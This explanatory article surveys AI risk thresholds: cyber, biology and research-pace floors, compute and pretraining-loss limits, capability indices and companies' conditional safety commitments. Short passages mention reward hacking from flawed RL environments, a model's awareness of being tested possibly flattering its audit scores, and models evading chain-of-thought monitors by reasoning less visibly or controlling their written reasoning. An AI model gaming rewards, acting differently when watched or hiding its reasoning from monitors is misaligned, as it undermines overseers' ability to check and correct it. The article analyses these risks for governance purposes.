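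The estimate is also of little help in deciding where on the scale of ability the threshold should go. About 73 per cent of the $67.9 billion comes from low-skill crime such as phishing and email fraud. By the paper's figures, an AI model that never completes the simulated intrusion still adds $49.9 billion a year, roughly fifty times the $1 billion reference figure. If $1 billion were really the limit, the threshold would have to be far below the level of ability the paper proposes. The reference figure is also only loosely comparable to the estimate, because it comes from California's definition of a single catastrophic incident, while the estimate adds up a year of mostly small losses.

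### A common floor for cyber capability

Anterola and colleagues therefore say that their proposed cyber floor does not depend on the dollar figures. A floor is a minimum threshold for every developer, though any developer may adopt a stricter one. The test is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. If a model completes the whole attack even once within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, it reaches the floor and its developer must strengthen safeguards.

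No model released before 2026 had completed the test. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps and completed none of its ten attempts. Two models released that April did better, though both still averaged only about 22 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 in a first evaluation and 6 of 10 in a later one. A common floor would have triggered stronger safeguards for both models, but of the two companies, only OpenAI had a formal cyber threshold at the time. An outside auditor could repeat this test, but would find it much harder to check a threshold like Google DeepMind's, which is defined as "additional expected harm at severe scale".

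To keep the result from depending on a single lucky run, the paper requires the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for the true success rate behind a small number of trials, to be above zero. For 2 successes in 10, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 3 to 56 per cent. But any success puts the lower end above zero. One success in ten puts it at about 0.25 per cent, so a single success always reaches the floor and the formula adds no protection. Running more trials makes a lucky crossing more likely. A model with a true success rate of 1 per cent has about a 10 per cent chance of reaching the floor in ten trials and a 63 per cent chance in a hundred.

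One success may still be a reasonable trigger, because it proves that the model can complete the attack. A developer that wants to guard against a lucky success needs a minimum above zero. If the lower end had to exceed 5 per cent, a model would need three successes in ten, and GPT-5.5 would fall short. Zero was chosen partly because any other figure would be easier to dispute.

Ten failures do not prove much either. Anterola and colleagues list models that scored 0 out of 10 as having a success rate below 5 per cent, but at 95 per cent confidence that score is compatible with a true rate as high as 31 per cent. A model with a true rate of 20 per cent, the rate GPT-5.5 achieved, would fail all ten attempts about one time in nine. Performance also improved by up to 59 per cent when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and showed no sign of levelling off. Fixing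 the budget makes models comparable, but a well-funded attacker can spend more than the test allows.

The authors propose higher floors for finding software flaws autonomously and for breaking into well-defended targets without help. These floors matter more for the leading models, because AI systems have already found large numbers of real flaws in open-source software. But no regulator can enforce any of the floors yet, since laws such as California's hold a company only to its own framework.

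### Why biology has no number yet

Anterola and colleagues found no defensible floor for biology. They divide an attack into planning, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion, and the same multiplication applies. Records of breaches and losses can correct a bad estimate for cybercrime, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often a whole attempt succeeds, or how many people a success kills. Specialists can make careful guesses for each stage, but there are no outcomes to check them against.

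The 32-step range also has no biological counterpart. No test was found that met all three conditions: leading models had not already mastered it, several groups had validated it, and it covered the whole chain. Written questions about planning an attack no longer distinguish between the best models, and formulation and delivery have no agreed tests.

They do specify how a future floor should work. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and a computer would combine many random draws from those estimates into a range for how much the model raises the overall chance of success. The floor would apply if the 90th percentile of that range exceeded a factor fixed in advance, such as two. The help would also have to be concentrated in acquisition, formulation and delivery, where physical obstacles and the need for hands-on skill now hold attackers back.

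The paper's reason for this last condition is that better planning would leave the overall chance of success unchanged. Its own formula implies otherwise unless the attacker was already almost certain to plan well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises the chance of a sound plan from 40 to 80 per cent, while the chance of completing everything else stays at 1 in 1,000. The overall chance doubles, from 0.04 to 0.08 per cent. With ten attempts a year and a million deaths per success, this small increase adds 4,000 expected deaths a year. Whether that is tolerable depends mainly on the number of attempts and the death toll, the quantities for which there is least evidence.

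### Measuring the pace of AI research

The third floor, for AI that automates AI research, is set without a harm calculation. Faster research could worsen every other danger, but nobody has seen it happen on a large scale, so Anterola and colleagues see no feasible way to trace how it would lead to harm. They instead base the floor on a pace of progress that the leading companies already treat as serious in their own thresholds. The floor is progress at five times the earlier trend, caused by AI and sustained for at least three months.

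The figure comes from OpenAI's threshold, which is met when model generations arrive in a fifth of the usual time for several months. Anthropic's threshold is double the usual rate of progress, which the authors take as an average over a year. If "several months" means three, both thresholds imply twelve months of progress beyond the trend, because three months at five times the usual rate yields fifteen months of ordinary progress and a year at double the rate yields twenty-four.

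The paper measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the company reported a score of 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 161 for Mythos Preview, released 134 days later, a pace of 43.6 points a year. The pace between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 16.4 points a year, so progress had become about 2.7 times as fast, well short of five times.

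This test is easier to audit than a judgement about how much AI helps researchers, but it cannot show why progress sped up. A company that bought far more computing power could reach the floor without automating anything, though the authors think faster progress may justify extra safeguards whatever its cause. Like OpenAI's own measure, the test is a lagging indicator, and a company could stay below the floor by delaying a release. The earlier trend has to stay fixed, because if it included the faster years, it would rise with progress and the test might never detect a break.

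### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Experts like the idea of risk thresholds more than they like the available estimates of risk. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 166 of the 379 people invited in autumn 2024. Respondents rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, they agreed that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions (1.22), but only mildly supported using them to set capability thresholds (0.56). The average response to a strict rule against deploying any system that exceeds a risk threshold was neutral (0.00).

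Their worries were similar to those of Koessler and colleagues: that companies might play down risks to stay under a limit (1.44) and that reliable ways of estimating risk are lacking (1.23). People outside the private sector favoured basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (0.70), while those in the private sector were close to neutral (−0.08).

The survey is modest evidence for the approach. Only 116 people finished it, and none were asked directly whether thresholds are a suitable tool, which may have made thresholds seem desirable. Jonas Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, and several of the survey's definitions came from it. But respondents gave the proposal's central step only lukewarm support, so they were not simply endorsing whatever the researchers preferred.

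They had firmer views about who should set thresholds. They strongly opposed leaving the decision to companies alone (−1.43), more mildly opposed leaving it to governments alone (−0.42), and favoured panels that also include researchers, civil society and the people affected (1.08). Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the best claim to set risk limits, because the public bears much of the harm while companies take the profit. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted independent evaluators to check developers' estimates, and said no organisation should both advise a developer and audit it.

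Critics can object that no calculation can determine how much risk is tolerable. Someone has to decide what a life is worth, how to weigh a possible catastrophe against medical advances, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. These are political choices, and a precise limit for AI could make them look like technical ones. Even experienced regulators disagree. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability that authorities accept ranges from 1 in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for certain fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

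Koessler and colleagues accept that the choice is hard, but argue that companies already make it implicitly whenever they decide to develop or release a model. Northfield's threshold of three successes in ten is an example. A threshold of one would restrict harmless models more often, and a threshold of six would let dangerous ones through more often. By choosing three, Northfield has accepted some risk to towns' water supplies, even if nobody at the company has estimated how much.

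## The case for a general measure such as compute or training loss

A developer can set a capability threshold, or estimate an expected harm, only for a danger that somebody has already thought of. Northfield's ten attempts on a replica water utility would not show whether a model had also learned to forge bank transfers. New abilities have often surprised models' developers, so some researchers want extra duties to depend on a general measure of how advanced a model is. Such a measure should be available before anyone has found the dangerous ability, and its result should be hard to dispute. The main candidates are training compute and, since November 2026, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before.

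### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler set out the case for compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Models trained with more compute had generally been more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage. Developers also know early how much compute a model will take, and outsiders can check the figure. Few companies can afford very large training runs, so a high threshold exempts everyone else. Heim and Koessler proposed compute as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, without claiming that it shows what a model can do. They wanted regulators to choose safeguards based on other evidence.

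Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, expected the filter to miss too much. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. Better data and methods were letting new small models beat older large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, which was less than a year older and had more than twenty times as many parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, the Llama model needed about a fifth as much training compute. Hooker also pointed out that the "scaling laws" linking compute to performance predict a model's loss, which is a poor guide to which specific capabilities it will have.

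Both papers came out before the first reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Developers produce these models largely through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were building their laws around pretraining just as companies were turning to this alternative. He also saw growing evidence that pretraining was reaching its limits, which progress in 2026 has contradicted. But the shift to reasoning models weakened compute as a measure. California and New York count the compute used for reinforcement learning but not the compute a model uses when it runs, even though more of the latter also improves its answers.

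Gains in training efficiency are a bigger problem for any fixed compute threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. If a legislature doesn't update its threshold, developers can train steadily more capable models without reaching it.

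#### Leading models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. These included some models that had advanced the frontier, and some had taken much less, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that the total includes the later stages of training. But McCandlish's statement doesn't cover every model, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to that post that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

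Under the California and New York definitions, a company that has trained one model above 10^26 operations remains a frontier developer. But its models below that threshold are not "frontier models", however capable they are, so it can release them without the usual report. A company that always stayed below the threshold would escape both laws. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports the view of Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that a developer might keep up with the best models indefinitely without a single training run above 10^26.

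McCandlish said the Hugging Face break-in had already fallen outside the rules because they relied on this threshold. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10^25 for large developers, the figure the EU already uses. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. But if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a tenfold cut will offset only about fifteen months of improvement.

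### A limit on loss

Pretraining loss takes some of this efficiency into account. If a better method produces a better predictor from the same compute, the loss falls. In an essay OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use loss to set common limits on how far they develop their models.

Researchers measure loss on text that they kept out of the model's training data. At each point in the text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If a model gave two correct tokens probabilities of 50 and 20 per cent, the negative logarithms would be 0.69 and 1.61, and the loss would be 1.15. A model that predicted every token correctly and with certainty would have a loss of zero. Pachocki calls the measure log-perplexity,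 because perplexity is another way of expressing the same average.

Pachocki reported the figures below for OpenAI's own code, the test data the company relies on most. The second column converts each figure to the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
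|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

Nobody could have predicted that a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would lead to new mathematics. Pachocki thinks pretraining creates abilities that stay hidden until prompting or further training brings them out, so a low loss is a reason for caution even when tests have found nothing. He doesn't know what abilities will appear between 0.70 and 0.68, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

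He proposes a first limit on development, based on perplexity and other measurements, though he did not put a number on it. Developers could go past this limit only after reaching a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects today's methods of checking alignment to work less well as models improve, and doubts that safety research can keep up if AI starts to speed up pretraining research.

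There may be little time left to set a threshold. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. An unreleased OpenAI model from November scored 0.732, according to 机器之心. At the recent pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later and 0.68 after about four months. At the old pace, reaching 0.70 would take almost a year and a half. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation.

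#### The weaknesses Pachocki concedes

Pachocki lists four weaknesses. The easiest to see is that developers cannot yet compare their figures. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has one of 0.761, but the companies use different test data and units, so these figures don't show that Fable is three times better. Even with the same data, the average loss per token depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, with a total loss of 760. If one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their average losses are 0.76 and 0.95.

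Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model avoids this problem by using OpenAI's tokenizer, so its score of 0.819 on OpenAI's test data is directly comparable. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggested that companies report bits per byte instead. This measure divides the loss by the length of the raw text, so the choice of tokens does not affect the result. Companies would still need common test data that no developer had trained on.

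Loss also does not correspond to any task that people care about. Pachocki accepts this, but the limit is then hard to set. He has a handful of examples from one company's models, and almost everything about AI was improving at the time, so any falling number would have seemed to predict new abilities. The figures give no reason to set the limit at 0.70 instead of 0.72.

Limits on training loss are also hard to set because nobody knows how low the loss can go. It cannot reach zero, since some of what people write is unpredictable. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near the minimum, while each small reduction in loss brings a larger gain in ability. Limits set at equal intervals of loss would then allow increasingly large gains in ability between safety checks.

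The remaining weakness in his argument is that loss does not measure improvements made after pretraining, especially chain-of-thought reasoning. Kaplan based much of his reply on this point.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shares Pachocki's main aim of avoiding AI that improves itself without human oversight. He published Anthropic's loss figures in response and called loss an excellent research tool, but he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

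*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's main example, which compares OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column of the table adds an invented limit of 0.89 that no developer may go below.

| Model | Loss | Capability score | Under a limit of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
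| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped |

The limit stops GPT-4.5 but allows two more capable models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o1 and o3 went through large-scale reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. The effect is smaller in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates a model's likely minimum capability but does not limit its maximum.

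Pachocki's proposal can be partly defended. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lack reasoning training, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, is clearly more capable. If pretraining determines what later training can draw out, giving GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training as o3 might have produced a stronger model than o3, so there was some sense in stopping GPT-4.5 first. But a limit on loss alone would still have let through o3, the most capable model in the table. Pachocki had proposed "perplexity and other measurements", so the example mainly shows how much his proposal would depend on the other measurements.

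#### Making a model look worse

Kaplan's second objection is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Researchers now try to make loss as low as possible, but under a limit they would have a reason to keep the reported figure high. 机器之心 lists several ways Kaplan thinks they could do so without much damage to the finished model:

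- change how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) declines near the end of pretraining;
- add a second training objective alongside predicting the next token;
- switch to a method such as text diffusion, which does not produce the same kind of loss;
- let the format of the test data drift away from that of the training data.

A company would lose almost nothing by raising its model's training loss to avoid a threshold, because customers do not pay for low loss. To lower its score on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results, and an auditor is more likely to catch a false report than a deliberately raised loss. This argument is weaker for models that only the company's own researchers use, because they have no customers and testers can lower their scores by giving them poor tools. An index would therefore also need outside checks.

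#### Which stage of training is more dangerous

Kaplan also worries that if companies could not improve pretraining, they would probably apply more reinforcement learning to smaller base models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, sets of tasks and rewards on which its models practise. A badly designed reward in just one of them can teach a model to seek higher scores in ways its developers did not intend.

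His evidence comes from four models that went through the same later training. In automated alignment audits, where a lower score means less misbehaviour, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Behaviour improved as the base model grew larger and stronger. But four models from one company are a small sample, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may partly explain its good behaviour.

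However, better pretraining makes models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves chain-of-thought monitors with less to read. Kaplan agrees, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models. He expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch, and considers unlimited reinforcement learning the greater risk. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published an experiment that compares the two dangers directly, so choosing what to limit depends partly on judging which stage of training is more dangerous.

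### How a capability index works

Kaplan would give more weight to a model's abilities after all its training, as a capability index measures them. A single benchmark cannot do this for long, because models soon saturate it. Ho and colleagues combined around 40 benchmarks of different difficulty to place about 200 models on one scale. They assume that each model has a capability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. In its basic form, the relationship is:

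expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, a model with a capability of 1 should score about 12 per cent, one with a capability of 2 should score 50, and one with 3 should score 88. Models with capabilities of 5 and 6 would both score over 99 per cent, and only a harder benchmark could separate them. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

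An index of this kind captures the gains that training loss does not. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the public version, reports that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. o3 also scores higher than o1 on that version (147 compared with 143), so the gap in Kaplan's example is not unique to Anthropic's index.

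But capability indices and training loss give different dates for when progress sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was barely moving. In 2026 the loss began to fall much faster, and the indices show no matching change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that researchers at METR tentatively attribute the gap to differences in how well models use extra output, such as long reasoning, which can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. A rule that slowed development whenever progress accelerated would have taken effect almost two years earlier if it used an index instead of loss.

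The index has weaknesses too, since it reduces many abilities to one number and developers can train for the benchmarks without making a model better at anything else. A general score can also miss a specialised danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area and still do badly on general tests. Anyone can inspect Epoch's method, but Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and the reference page *Epoch AI* warns that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

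The index also becomes available later than loss, since developers have to finish training before they can test the result. Kaplan therefore wants to keep loss as an early warning and combine it with other measures:

- a capability index for the finished model;
- direct tests of whether the model can evade monitoring;
- a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far people remain involved.

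Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures, including those for unreleased models. Kaplan also supports a wait of some days before a company uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. This package would be much harder to game than a limit on loss. But it would lose much of the simplicity that makes a single number attractive, because someone would have to decide what to do when the measures disagreed.

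### Binding the company instead of the model

Regulators could avoid some of these problems by placing duties on companies rather than individual models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), with research spending as one possible trigger. A company that spends heavily on advanced AI would have to meet standards for security, testing and internal use even if its latest model crossed no technical threshold.

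Other fields of law already set obligations by size. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of American banks with at least $250 billion in assets, which the Federal Reserve scrutinises more closely. Businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue can be exempt from federal labour record-keeping rules. Size is easy to check, and a company can usually tell in advance whether a rule will apply to it.

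Some dangers also come from how a company operates as a whole. Thieves may steal a model before its release, or staff may give it too much freedom on internal systems. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors examine a company's security, internal use of AI and decision-making along with its models. Assessing the whole company would also work better when training is efficient. A developer may need less than 10^26 FLOP for the final run but far more for experiments, synthetic data and failed attempts, all of which appear in its research budget.

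Unlike a revenue threshold, a research spending threshold would cover a start-up that has billions from investors but nothing yet to sell. California's revenue test only narrows the group that the compute threshold already covers.

A spending threshold would still miss a small group that adapts an open-weight model for a dangerous purpose. It would also burden large companies whose models turn out to be harmless, although Brundage and colleagues suggest that technically skilled regulators could quickly exempt them. A company's size does not indicate which of its models need safeguards, so the regulator would still have to test them.

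Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would go further and limit the total compute a company devotes to improving AI capabilities. This would remove one of the incentives that worry Kaplan. A company that moved a fifth of its compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning might keep its training loss above a limit, but the total compute counted under their rule would not change.

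A rule that covered only capabilities research would give companies a reason to relabel that research as something else. The safest definition would count everything an AI company does, but it would discourage safety research and leave less compute for outside users. Westover and Sheffield propose exempting such work, and would rather count some harmless activities than miss ones that speed up progress. They suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety research and product development if these prove too hard to police.

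## The case that a threshold loses its purpose once others have crossed it

Whatever a threshold measures, it applies only to developers under the authority of whoever set it. The argument that thresholds eventually become moot, or pointless, starts from this limit:

1. A threshold binds some developers and leaves others free.
2. The free developers eventually reach the same level of ability.
3. An attacker whom a restrained developer turns away can then use a free developer's model.
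4. The restrained developer goes on paying for its safeguards, which no longer protect anyone.

Suppose a competitor, Eastvale, starts selling an equally good model to anyone who asks. Twenty groups a year want to attack a water utility, and each now has a 3 per cent chance of success whatever Northfield does. Northfield's vetting used to cut the harm added by its model from 0.4 successful attacks a year to 0.02, but now it prevents no attacks. It still costs Northfield sales, and it may turn away small engineering firms that would have used the model to find a utility's weaknesses before an attacker did. If enough customers move to Eastvale, Northfield also loses the income and influence it might have used to make the industry more careful.

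Several AI companies have responded by making some of their promises depend on what their rivals do. Some researchers instead want more effort on adaptation, which means preparing society to withstand a capability that many people will have.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Karnofsky anticipated the problem in 2024, suggesting that if-then commitments include "escape clauses" for a company whose unrestrained competitors were close to overtaking it. Anthropic's policy already had one. Williams and Freund describe how it was broadened in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research centre GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds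 without equivalent protection.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since 24 February 2026, extends this reasoning to the whole policy. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks every developer should do. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

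The table summarises both sets of measures. ASL-3 is Anthropic's existing package of filters, monitoring, access controls and security. RAND Security Level 4 is a standard for protecting a model's weights from theft by hostile states.

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
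| Helping expert-backed teams to make new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Extend ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on specific threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND Level 4 |
| Opportunities for an AI system to commit high-stakes sabotage | Report on the system's abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that the system will not carry out such sabotage |
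| Automating or dramatically speeding up research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and test the models' behaviour | Make a strong argument that state-backed users, company insiders and the AI itself are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and sabotage. For automated research, it says it cannot guarantee safety alone.

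Earlier versions of the policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, but version 3.0 drops that commitment. In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay, if necessary, a model that could double the pace of AI progress. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, every competitor that has one can show that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic has yet to match their safeguards. Neither promise covers the situation that worries Anthropic most, a close race in which one competitor is careless.

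If Anthropic goes ahead partly because other companies' models already pose similar risks, it must compare its safeguards with theirs in its risk report and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which left the level of risk unclear. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The federal government had moved slowly on safety. One company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone, since RAND considers security against the most capable attackers "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old policy discouraged Anthropic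 from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences would be so expensive.

Most of these problems would exist even if Anthropic had no careless rivals, so the mootness argument explains only part of the change. Anthropic also acted on that argument in advance. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, had "not yet arisen".

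OpenAI requires its full safeguards by default. If it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. To do so, it must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the shorter version in OpenAI's announcement, "we may adjust our requirements".

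OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require any public acknowledgement at this step.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, similarly says that certain safeguards would effectively reduce society's risk "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Google decides whether a model has crossed a misuse threshold by comparing it with a world without generative AI, so competitors' progress does not affect that decision. But once a model has crossed the threshold, Google reasons that releasing it probably adds little risk if equally capable public models have few safeguards.

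### What critics say about conditional promises

The argument that a threshold loses its purpose once others have crossed it can excuse a company that follows them, but not one that crosses first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic's old exception applied only when another developer had passed a threshold or was about to, and depended on Anthropic adding little risk of its own. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may cross first and add a lot of risk. Its safeguards would then still matter, because an attacker would have no equally capable, unguarded model to turn to. This criticism is weaker for chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections whatever others do.

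Mowshowitz also argues that people relied on the earlier promise, and that breaking it makes it harder for companies and governments to trust each other later. He does not think Anthropic should pause just because it once said it would, and he prefers an open change of policy to a quiet breach.

Williams and Freund worry about losing the signal that a pause would send. If a company stopped work on a valuable model, governments would have reason to believe the danger was serious. They would not get the same signal if the company reported that the risk was unacceptable but defended the release. Other companies may also follow Anthropic's example by weakening their conditions for halting development, and they could do so without adopting its new risk reports. Such conditions appear in 8 of 12 company policies, according to a METR count cited by Anterola and colleagues.

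Williams and Freund nonetheless think the change was better than the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept its promise, it would have either paused and fallen behind or used the escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't.

Conditional promises may also help create the situation they are meant for, because each company that relaxes its safeguards gives the next one a reason to do the same. The result could be the risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum warns of, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls a "boiling frog" scenario. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) similarly argues that a country that weakens its risk thresholds to stay ahead in an arms race with other states may put unreliable AI into its own infrastructure and defences, where adversaries can exploit it.

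OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than a careless rival gives limited reassurance. If the rival's filters stopped half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI could keep that promise while reducing the share its own filters stop from 99 to 60 per cent. Any real protection would have to come from its other condition, that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

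Companies can still restrain themselves without a binding promise. In February, Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause even when its policy did not require it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that in October Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Nathan Calvin, a critic of version 3.0 of the policy, by listing costly decisions, including strict biological filters and a delay to Mythos.

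On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considered this a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Amodei also called for a law that would let regulators block dangerous models. Williams and Freund had said that Anthropic's own reasoning required it to push harder for regulation. But the delay itself was voluntary, and nobody could have held Anthropic to it.

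### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them. She objects to the idea that society's only defence is to keep such models out of most people's hands indefinitely. She distinguishes rules aimed at the most advanced models from rules aimed at a fixed level of ability. The most advanced models need huge computing clusters, which a government can track. But the cost of reaching any fixed level, such as the ability to help a novice make a pathogen, falls quickly. A government that tried to contain that ability indefinitely would have to monitor more and more people, who would need less and less equipment.

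Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For cyberattacks, she suggests helping the operators of critical infrastructure to rework their security, building the best models' abilities into defensive software before attackers get them, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests:

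- screening orders for synthetic DNA and other key materials;
- developing universal flu vaccines and broad-spectrum antivirals, with the capacity to produce them quickly;
- stockpiling protective equipment;
- expanding the systems that detect and monitor disease.

She offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in either field.

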